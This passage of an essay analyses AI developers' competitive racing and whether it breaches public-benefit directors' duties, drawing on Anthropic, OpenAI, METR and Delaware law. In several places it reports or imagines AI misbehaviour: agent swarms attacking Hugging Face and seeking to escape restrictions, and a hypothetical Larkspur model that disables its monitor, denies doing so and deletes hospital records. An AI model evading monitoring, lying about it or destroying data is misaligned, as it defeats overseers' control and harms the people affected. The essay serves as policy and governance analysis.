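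This makes some sense. If a criminal can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT protects fewer people than it would have before. OpenAI might then lose customers by keeping the safeguard, without making anyone much safer.

Several developers can reason this way in turn. Suppose Larkspur's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Larkspur could drop to 70% and still be more protective than its rival. A third developer could then compare itself with both and choose 65%. Each might honestly judge that its own change added little risk, even as the total rose. OpenAI's conditions, especially the public announcement, make this less likely, but OpenAI itself would judge how much risk its adjustment added.

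The clause resembles a strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a developer starts by taking precautions and then copies its rival's previous move. The threat to drop precautions in response can keep rivals careful in a long race, but it makes no difference to the outcome of a short one, because a careless rival can win anyway.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warned could weaken standards across the industry. Some had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a careful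 company with a vague framework would score badly.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Starting in 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

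Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If the others kept developing AI without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the developer that paused would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that a single company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards.

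The main argument closely matches the table of Larkspur's choices, in which a developer that is careful alone gets almost nothing and its careless rival wins. The argument may well be correct, but the same reasoning leads both developers in the model to the outcome that is worse for both. A promise to pause was also one of the few ways Anthropic had to show rivals that it could be trusted.

Anthropic dropped a safety promise about its future conduct and gave its rivals as a reason. This is some of the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, and dropping it does not show that the company skipped any precaution it would otherwise have taken.

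Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary, and had revised it four more times by July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company accepted in a roadmap published in October that rules for releasing dangerous models might also need to address the pace of research, and it planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

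In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to interview about fifteen Anthropic employees and examine internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

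METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

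Faster progress can make AI less safe even if nobody skips a test. Suppose Larkspur spends ten weeks testing each model. If its rivals double their pace, they make as much progress in those ten weeks as they used to in twenty, so each week of testing puts Larkspur at a greater disadvantage. Its researchers also have half as long to understand one generation of models before the next arrives. AI may speed up safety research too, but METR's estimate covers only capabilities and doesn't measure whether safety research is keeping up.

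The acceleration may also lead developers to expect a shorter race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without human help. If developers believe that, they are in the kind of short race in which Han and colleagues found precautions hardest to sustain.

METR's estimate is much weaker evidence that competition is to blame. A developer with no rivals would probably also use AI to speed up its research. Competition might explain why Anthropic uses the extra speed to build more capable models rather than to do more testing, but METR did not measure that.

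Rivalry between AI developers has kept some evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been right, since helping rivals move faster could make the race more dangerous. But the public cannot check METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence.

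In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A late warning is less useful, but neither report suggests that Anthropic delayed this one because of a rival.

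### Testing time and safety staff

Figures on testing time are scarce and come mostly from journalists and former employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

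Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But one of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had become apparent only after two months. Automated tests are good at checking for dangers that someone has already thought of, but may be less good at finding unexpected ones.

Safety spending and staffing are even harder to measure. Besides OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its safety team, Not For Private Gain notes significant turnover among the company's safety staff, including its head of safety systems, who announced his departure in July 2026. People leave jobs for many reasons, and a company can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its budget falls.

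The same critics describe how OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident became public. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed its hacking tests three days later. That looks hasty in retrospect. Rivalry could explain the quick restart, but so could engineers believing they had fixed the problem.

### Delays and pauses

Developers do sometimes slow down, as OpenAI did over Astra and, before that, at the request of its Safety and Security Committee. At the end of November, nine months after it stopped promising to pause alone, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on new protections. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco reports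 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that he wanted safety measures to keep up with the pace of development.

These decisions are hard to explain if developers always do whatever wins the race. They fit Armstrong and colleagues' model better than they may appear to, because a developer that is clearly ahead can be somewhat cautious and still win, and Anthropic seems to have been ahead. The hacking incidents had also made carelessness riskier for everyone. But delaying general release does not necessarily slow the training of the next model, and six weeks may be less than Anthropic would have taken without rivals behind it.

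Frontier models also make some safety research possible. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research investigated how hundreds of capable AI agents cooperate to escape their restrictions, which nobody could have studied before such agents existed. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against badly made ones. Researchers need access to powerful models for this work, but not necessarily to the first or newest ones. A developer six months behind the leader could do much of it, and might have more time to finish.

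### How far competition is the cause

The best evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI wrote a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival, and Anthropic gave up a commitment partly because of its rivals. Amodei, who has a strong reason to defend Anthropic's strategy, writes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", and that being ahead "accelerates the field". Rivals probably influence both companies at least somewhat.

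It is much harder to show that rivalry made a particular model less safe. The reports of shortened tests are the strongest evidence, but they rely on anonymous sources and don't establish what longer tests would have found. The incidents of 2026 could have come from inexperience, since no one had supervised agents like these before.

Developers' internal records probably contain better evidence. They would show how long a developer planned to test each model, how long it actually tested it, and whether the plan changed after a rival announced a release. If Larkspur cut its biological weapons check by two weeks on the day its rival released a model, its directors could easily infer why. They could also ask for those records before approving the release of Larkspur's own model.

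## Can taking part in the race serve a public-benefit mission?

Even if racing makes AI more dangerous, one developer might still make the world safer by taking part. Anthropic's leaders have argued this for years. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument to California, saying that richer companies with no commitment to safety would otherwise have overtaken OpenAI. A public-benefit obligation gives directors a good reason to stay at the frontier if this argument is right, but may give them a reason to leave if it is wrong.

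### The argument for taking part

The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not this developer does.
2. It matters who leads.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can improve safety research, other companies' practices and the law.
4. It cannot do this, or not nearly as well, from behind.
5. Its presence speeds up the race only a little.

A developer that accepts all five can conclude that the world is safer with it in the race than without it. Amodei says this conclusion led to the founding of Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that a well-run Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without the company.

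Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he wants anyone to build AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. In his view, refusing to build AI would give up such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He therefore describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way", in which the company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets others to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

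By September Amodei no longer thought this was enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states, but he did not propose that anyone stop training models.

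Strictly speaking, Amodei is defending competition at the frontier, not racing. In November he denied that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The five premises don't require rushing either. A developer could accept all five and still refuse to set its schedule to match a rival's, though it might find this hard.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

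Anthropic has called its strategy "a calculated bet", in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still thinks a halt is infeasible.

Such a forecast can help make itself true. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and even a sound bank may fail. Likewise, if five developers each go ahead because they expect the other four to, all five predict correctly even though AI was not inevitable. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to support them and regulation can change where the money goes.

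A developer can answer that the race, like a bank run, is real whatever caused it. If Larkspur alone stops, the other four will carry on, just as a bank run continues when one depositor stays patient. That is a good argument against asking Larkspur to quit, but Larkspur should still work to reduce the pressure to race. Bank runs became rarer once governments insured deposits, and a developer that feels trapped can press for a similar remedy.

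Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By that standard, Amodei's proposals for AI legislation count in his favour. A company that called AI inevitable while lobbying against every law that might slow it down would have a much weaker case.

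The claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway is also incomplete without a date. Perhaps somebody will build it by 2040 even if Larkspur stays out, but it doesn't follow that somebody would build it by 2028. The difference could allow twelve more years of safety research.

### Does it matter who leads?

Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it is clearly better for a careful developer to lead the race than a careless one.

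It is harder to say which developers are careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that Altman also questioned Anthropic's approach on the eve of its listing, although he had an obvious interest in doing so.

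OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders each added another developer to the race in response to people they distrusted, and they may have been right about those people. But their belief that they are more careful is weak evidence that they are, because people who start such companies are likely to be unusually confident in their own judgment and become very rich if investors share that confidence.

This is the problem of motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. It doesn't prove Amodei wrong. He was working on AI's risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed, and somebody with a selfish motive can still have a sound argument. But his motives give directors a reason to have someone with nothing to gain check the argument.

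### China as a reason and as an excuse

Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has described a future in which the United States fails to restrict China's access to computing power, Chinese companies catch up or overtake, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. This risk may be the best reason to think it matters who leads, because few people would want the Chinese government to decide how everyone uses AI.

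In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control its own AI.

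Even if Bauschard is wrong, the fear of China justifies less than developers sometimes suggest. It is a reason for some developer in a democratic country to stay ahead of the Chinese ones, but not for Anthropic to be ahead of OpenAI or for OpenAI to hurry to catch Anthropic. If both companies are well ahead of China, they could slow down together and still stay ahead.

Directors could test whether China is the real reason by looking at what changes the schedule. China may well be the reason if Larkspur brings a training run forward after a Chinese developer makes a breakthrough, but it is probably an excuse if Larkspur does so because a local competitor has announced a release. Amodei does not use China as a reason for full speed. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's November essay, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take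 reasonable precautions.

### What a careful developer can change

Amodei expects a careful company to help by publishing safety methods that others adopt, showing that responsible practices are possible, and giving the public detailed analyses of the risks. A frontier company can also give people who worry about AI a chance to shape it. Carlsmith, for example, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

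The best recent evidence concerns outside evaluators. In September Anthropic committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. A White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and in November OpenAI announced evaluators of its own. This is roughly what a race to the top should look like. However, the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to invite evaluators in, so nobody can say how much of the change Anthropic caused.

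A company with influence can also use it badly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If this is true, Anthropic has used some of its political influence against the good that is supposed to justify its place at the frontier.

A developer also probably does not need to lead the race to have such influence. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company but concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz builds on this concession, arguing that if Anthropic could improve the industry from second place, it would have little reason to race to superintelligence while also pursuing a race to the top. He also thinks that even the safest company's standards are far too low.

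Amodei could reply that companies pay more attention to whoever is beating them. That is probably true, and a developer several years behind would have little to offer. But that is a reason to stay close to the frontier, which a company can do without trying to be first.

### Commercial pressure

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of money, and their investors want a return. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita expects that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, its share price will fall and investors will have reason to press for a change. NPR puts the combined stake of the company's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

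Amodei addressed this worry at the listing on 19 November. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the money it had raised strengthened its resolve. The Korean news report *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다"* (정, 2026) adds that he promised to build an incredibly successful company.

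The promise was tested eleven days later, when Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic gave up some speed while its new stockholders were watching closely, though six weeks is a fairly short delay.

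NPR reports that all seven co-founders, with a majority of the voting stockholders, could dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Tallarita fears that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. That is easier to imagine with a great deal of money at stake, even if everyone involved sincerely believed the trustees were wrong.

### How much speed can safety work make up for?

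Amodei admits that Anthropic accelerates the field by being ahead, but says the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic leads others to race to superintelligence by doing so itself. A new developer also brings in money that might have gone elsewhere. But if it had stayed out, some of its engineers would have done the same work for a rival, so its net effect on the race's pace could be small.

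A simple example can show how much acceleration is too much. Suppose there are four developers, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster when it builds advanced AI. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If a future without a disaster is worth 100 and one with a disaster is worth 0, the expected value is about 81.5.

Larkspur is thinking of becoming the fifth developer. Its safety methods are so good that the others would copy them, and every developer's risk, including its own, would fall to 3%. The total risk would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%. But Larkspur's entry would also make AI arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. If each developer's risk doubles for every two years of research lost, losing *t* years multiplies it by 2 to the power of *t*/2.

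| | Risk per developer | Total risk | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Larkspur stays out** | 5.0% | 18.5% | 81.5 |
| **Larkspur enters, no time lost** | 3.0% | 14.1% | 85.9 |
| **Larkspur enters, 6 months lost** | 3.6% | 16.6% | 83.4 |
| **Larkspur enters, 10 months lost** | 4.0% | 18.5% | 81.5 |
| **Larkspur enters, 12 months lost** | 4.2% | 19.5% | 80.5 |
| **Larkspur enters, 24 months lost** | 6.0% | 26.6% | 73.4 |

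The break-even point is about ten months. Larkspur should enter the race only if doing so would bring advanced AI forward by less than that.

The answer depends heavily on how much Larkspur reduces the other developers' risk. If everyone's risk fell only to 4%, the break-even point would be about five days, because a fifth developer is another possible source of disaster. If Larkspur had a risk of just 1% but nobody copied it, the total risk would rise to 19.4% even with no time lost. A developer can therefore be far more careful than its rivals and still increase the total risk by joining them. To reduce that risk, it must change how the others behave or take the place of one of them.

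Larkspur's case is stronger under other assumptions. If only the first developer to succeed could cause a disaster, the number of developers would not matter, and cutting the risk from 5% to 3% would be worth losing almost eighteen months. Earlier AI would also bring cures sooner. If each year gained were worth one point, the original break-even time would move from ten months to about a year.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The more that extra time would reduce the risk, the less acceleration Anthropic's safety work can make up for. If losing one year doubled the risk, Larkspur's break-even point would fall to five months.

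Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI with the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, Anthropic may have done little harm by speeding up AI development in its early years. The most valuable time for this research is between the first models worth studying and the first ones capable of catastrophe. Making both arrive a year sooner would leave that period the same length, but accelerating after it has begun shortens it. Amodei thinks it has begun, so Anthropic may have been right to enter the race and still be moving too fast now.

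### The MisAnthropic statement

The best-known accusation that Anthropic has failed to live up to this argument is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by CAIS and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), even though the company itself warns that people could lose control of such AI and that it could put too much power in a few hands. The signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

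The signatories disagree about many things. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. Oliver Hart, the economist behind the theory of amoral drift, also signed, as did the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

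The coalition is so broad that the statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but this also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Verdon presumably doesn't object to fast development, so his signature is weak evidence about whether racing is wrong. Some signatories may care mostly about Anthropic's political power, and a few have worked for its competitors. According to Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, they share a fear of any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

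The charges vary in strength. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone in February, but it published its reasons, so the charge that it did so "quietly" seems unfair. CAIS says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. That is a serious inconsistency, unless the company tells investors as plainly as it tells the public that it may have to hold back. Its prospectus did warn investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate. The signatories don't compare Anthropic with its rivals, beyond saying that it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. Anthropic's argument for taking part requires it to be safer than whoever would replace it, which could be true even if it is unsafe.

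Anthropic has responded to its critics in general terms. Ten days after the statement appeared, Nolan quoted a spokesperson who repeated that the company seeks "a race to the top on safety" and said it remained true to its vision. That reply doesn't address the charge that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI. Amodei came closer to addressing it at the end of November, when he called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and announced the 14-day wait.

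### Altman on the race

At a conference in New York on the day the statement appeared, Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". According to NPR, he called this "a bad thing" and said the moment required "more caution, not less caution".

Altman's other remarks in autumn 2026 are mixed. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In October he resisted Anthropic's call for slower development and argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, 2026). By the end of November he wanted limits on superintelligence but still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

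A developer can call the race bad and still take part in it without being hypocritical. In the simplest race models, every developer would prefer a slower race, but each loses by slowing down alone. However, OpenAI's chief executive has told its directors that the race is dangerous, so they can no longer treat it as harmless and should be able to explain what OpenAI is doing to make it less dangerous.

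### Whose consent counts?

Soares asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can build it more safely than your competitors. He says he is not confident of the answer. A private person might decide by weighing the likely results and consulting her conscience, but a director with a public-benefit obligation has less freedom, because the law gave her powers to use for other people's benefit.

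People who entrust their property to someone else can usually consent to a risk or a conflict of interest if they understand it. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and there is no way to ask them all for consent. Hundreds of millions of customers have chosen to use ChatGPT, but in doing so they did not accept a risk of catastrophe for themselves, let alone for other people. Investors can agree to risk their own money, but they also cannot consent to danger on other people's behalf.

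Governments are the closest substitute. Voters can remove them, and they already decide how much risk power stations and new medicines may impose on the public. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave time for public debate. On that view, the public's lack of consent is a reason for his company to slow down. Karpf's title, *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, suggests more bluntly that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed.

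Consent matters most for the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, who owe their duties to the public. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of the people the company affects, but would not be legally bound if those people refused consent.

### Risk for the beneficiaries' own good

People often take risks with things they manage for others. A trustee who kept a child's whole inheritance in cash for fear of the stock market might be failing the child. So Altman is right that a mission to benefit humanity can't require a developer to avoid every risk. If AI could soon cure a disease that kills a million people a year, people would also die because of a delay.

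But trustees must usually spread their risks. A trustee who staked a child's entire inheritance on a single bet would be at fault even if the odds were good, because the child could not recover from losing. An expected-value calculation can leave this out. In the Larkspur example, entry with no time lost is better than staying out, but it still leaves a 14.1% chance of a disaster from which humanity could not recover. By contrast, people can recover from most scams and hacks, the risks Altman mentioned in October.

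A developer's strongest defence is that the risk exists whatever it does. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient a dangerous drug may be acting well if the patient would probably die without it. But this defence depends on the danger having another cause. If the doctor had helped to cause the illness, she could not use it, or would at least have to explain her part in the illness too. Similarly, a developer that has sped up the race is partly responsible for the emergency it says it is responding to.

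Developing AI faster can also benefit some people while putting others at risk. Someone with cancer may benefit greatly if AI arrives two years sooner, while her grandchildren would lose more from a catastrophe. Anthropic's certificate refers to the "long term benefit of humanity", which gives its directors a reason to consider the grandchildren's interests. They would find it harder to justify a large permanent risk with benefits that would have come a little later anyway.

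### Can "others would do worse" excuse a fiduciary?

An arms dealer who sells guns to a gang is not excused because another dealer would have sold them bigger ones. Courts also reject this excuse from a trustee who takes a bribe. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, the partner who secretly took the landlord's better deal would not have helped his case by showing that someone else in his place would have taken even more.

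However, choosing a strategy differs from taking a bribe. A charity that runs a hospital in a war zone may know that some patients will die from infections it lacks the equipment to prevent, but it can properly stay open because the nearest alternative is worse. Its directors are expected to compare the alternatives, and the directors of an AI developer can likewise ask who would lead the race if their company did not.

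The comparison can justify taking part, but not doing so carelessly. The hospital may stay open without enough equipment, but its surgeons still have to wash their hands. Larkspur's case for being at the frontier is that it is more careful than the company that would take its place. Each precaution it drops weakens that case, as when it releases a model halfway through a biological weapons check because a rival has just released one. If it drops enough of them, it becomes the kind of careless developer it entered the race to keep out.

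Racing without dropping any planned check is harder to classify. Larkspur's decision to start training in January might keep it close enough to the frontier to influence others, or it might just prompt its rivals to start even earlier. Its directors would need some evidence about which is more likely, and they should reconsider as that evidence changes. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A public-benefit company should also decide in advance what would convince it that its presence was making things worse, such as rivals continuing to match its speed but no longer copying its safety practices.

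Someone without a fortune at stake should judge that evidence, because Anthropic's co-founders would find it painful to conclude that the company should fall behind, even if they give most of their shares away. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no such stake. Each year, they could ask the board to estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race and how much safer it has made other developers, and then ask outside evaluators whether they believe the estimates.

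## How would a court judge a claim that racing breaches the duty?

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's pace breached its directors' duties. A lawyer would have to build the claim from general rules and from cases in other industries, namely ice cream, aircraft and student loans. Directors who never ask how much their company has sped up the race may have to explain to a judge why they didn't.

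Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has finished every test in its plan for a new model. In 4 of 200 trials, the model switched off a program monitoring it and then denied doing so. The safety staff don't know why and ask the board for three more months of tests. A rival will release a similar model next week, and the finance chief estimates that waiting would cost Larkspur $2 billion in sales. The seven directors read the staff's memo, question the head of safety for two hours, order extra monitoring, and vote to release the model in six days. They record two reasons in the minutes: the sales, and their belief that Larkspur must stay at the frontier to influence how others build AI.

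Five weeks later, the model switches off its monitor at a hospital group and deletes thousands of patient records. Larkspur pays $600 million to settle the hospital group's claims.

### What the claimant would have to prove

The claim has five steps:

1. The directors owed a duty that covered the decision.
2. Rivals set the pace.
3. The pace endangered the company's purpose or the public.
4. The directors knew this or failed to inform themselves.
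5. No good-faith reason tied to the mission explains the choice.

The duty is the easiest to prove, because it comes from the certificate of incorporation, a statute or an agreement with a state.

To show that competition determined Larkspur's schedule, the claimant would compare the schedule before and after the rival announced its release. Messages about the rival's release date would also help. General remarks by executives, such as Altman's about a "race dynamic", are weaker evidence because they describe the industry rather than a particular decision. Racing isn't unlawful in itself, so it would help the claimant mainly as evidence of motive.

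To prove danger, a claimant needs test results, logs and expert witnesses, and must also link the danger to the time cut from testing. If Larkspur's engineers found the fault within four days of the accident, three months of tests would probably have caught it. If they still don't understand it a year later, the directors can argue that waiting would have made no difference. A claimant who sued before any accident would have to rely on forecasts, and experts disagree widely about the risks of AI.

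Board papers and minutes are the best evidence of what the directors knew. Stockholders can often inspect some of a Delaware company's records before they sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their safety oversight for this reason. Delaware limited inspection mostly to formal records in 2025, so a stockholder would probably get the safety staff's memo but not an engineer's messages to a colleague.

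The directors' reasons are the hardest to challenge because a developer can nearly always say that it has to stay at the frontier for the public's sake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, warn that a benefit corporation can use the public as a "mere pretext" while pursuing profit. A claimant would want to know when the directors first gave this reason. It is more believable in a paper they discussed before voting than in a lawyer's letter written after an accident. The claimant could also ask whether the board ever acted on it when no money was at stake, for example by giving its safety methods to competitors.

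### The business judgment rule

In many suits against directors, the business judgment rule ends the case early. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. The claimant has to rebut this with facts. If she argues that the directors didn't inform themselves, she must show that they were grossly negligent in gathering information, not just a little careless. If she can't rebut the presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision had a rational purpose. At a company run for profit, avoiding the loss of $2 billion in sales easily qualifies.

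The rule makes sense because judges mostly see decisions that turned out badly, and directors who had to pay for every bad guess would take too few risks. But it is based on the assumption that stockholders bear the loss, and stockholders accept risk in return for profit and can spread their money across many companies. The hospital's patients did neither, so the rule is much better suited to a dispute about poor sales than to one about danger to strangers.

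### How Delaware's PBC statute protects directors

Section 365(b) gives public benefit corporations (PBCs) their own version of the rule, which protects informed and disinterested decisions about balancing. The Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender that was short of cash. A committee of its directors accepted money from two existing lenders, whose stake could then rise from about 25% to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no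 such duty, because they must consider more than the price.

Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b). The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they challenged only its search for a better price, not how it balanced the other interests. A claimant against Larkspur could make the opposite mistake by arguing only about safety. She would have to challenge how the directors balanced all the interests, and their two hours with the head of safety would make it hard to argue that they were uninformed.

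Section 365(b) does not protect a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook took this to mean corporate waste, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Waste is an exchange in which the company gets almost nothing for what it gives up, such as selling a data centre for a dollar. A dangerous release that earns $2 billion probably isn't waste, because the company gains from it, even though strangers take the risk.

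The ruling left open whether courts might review the sale of a PBC more strictly, by asking whether the balance its directors struck was within a reasonable range. Releasing a model isn't a sale of control, so Larkspur's claimant could not count on that stricter review, even if courts adopted it for sales.

Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes it harder to collect damages. A Delaware company's certificate can include a clause that spares directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause can't cover disloyalty or bad faith, but under section 365(c) a failure to balance interests counts as neither for this purpose, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A claimant might therefore prove that Larkspur's directors had not balanced the interests at all and still collect no damages from them.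 A developer that wanted its public benefit to carry more weight could give up this protection by adding a sentence to its certificate.

### Conflicts of interest and bad faith

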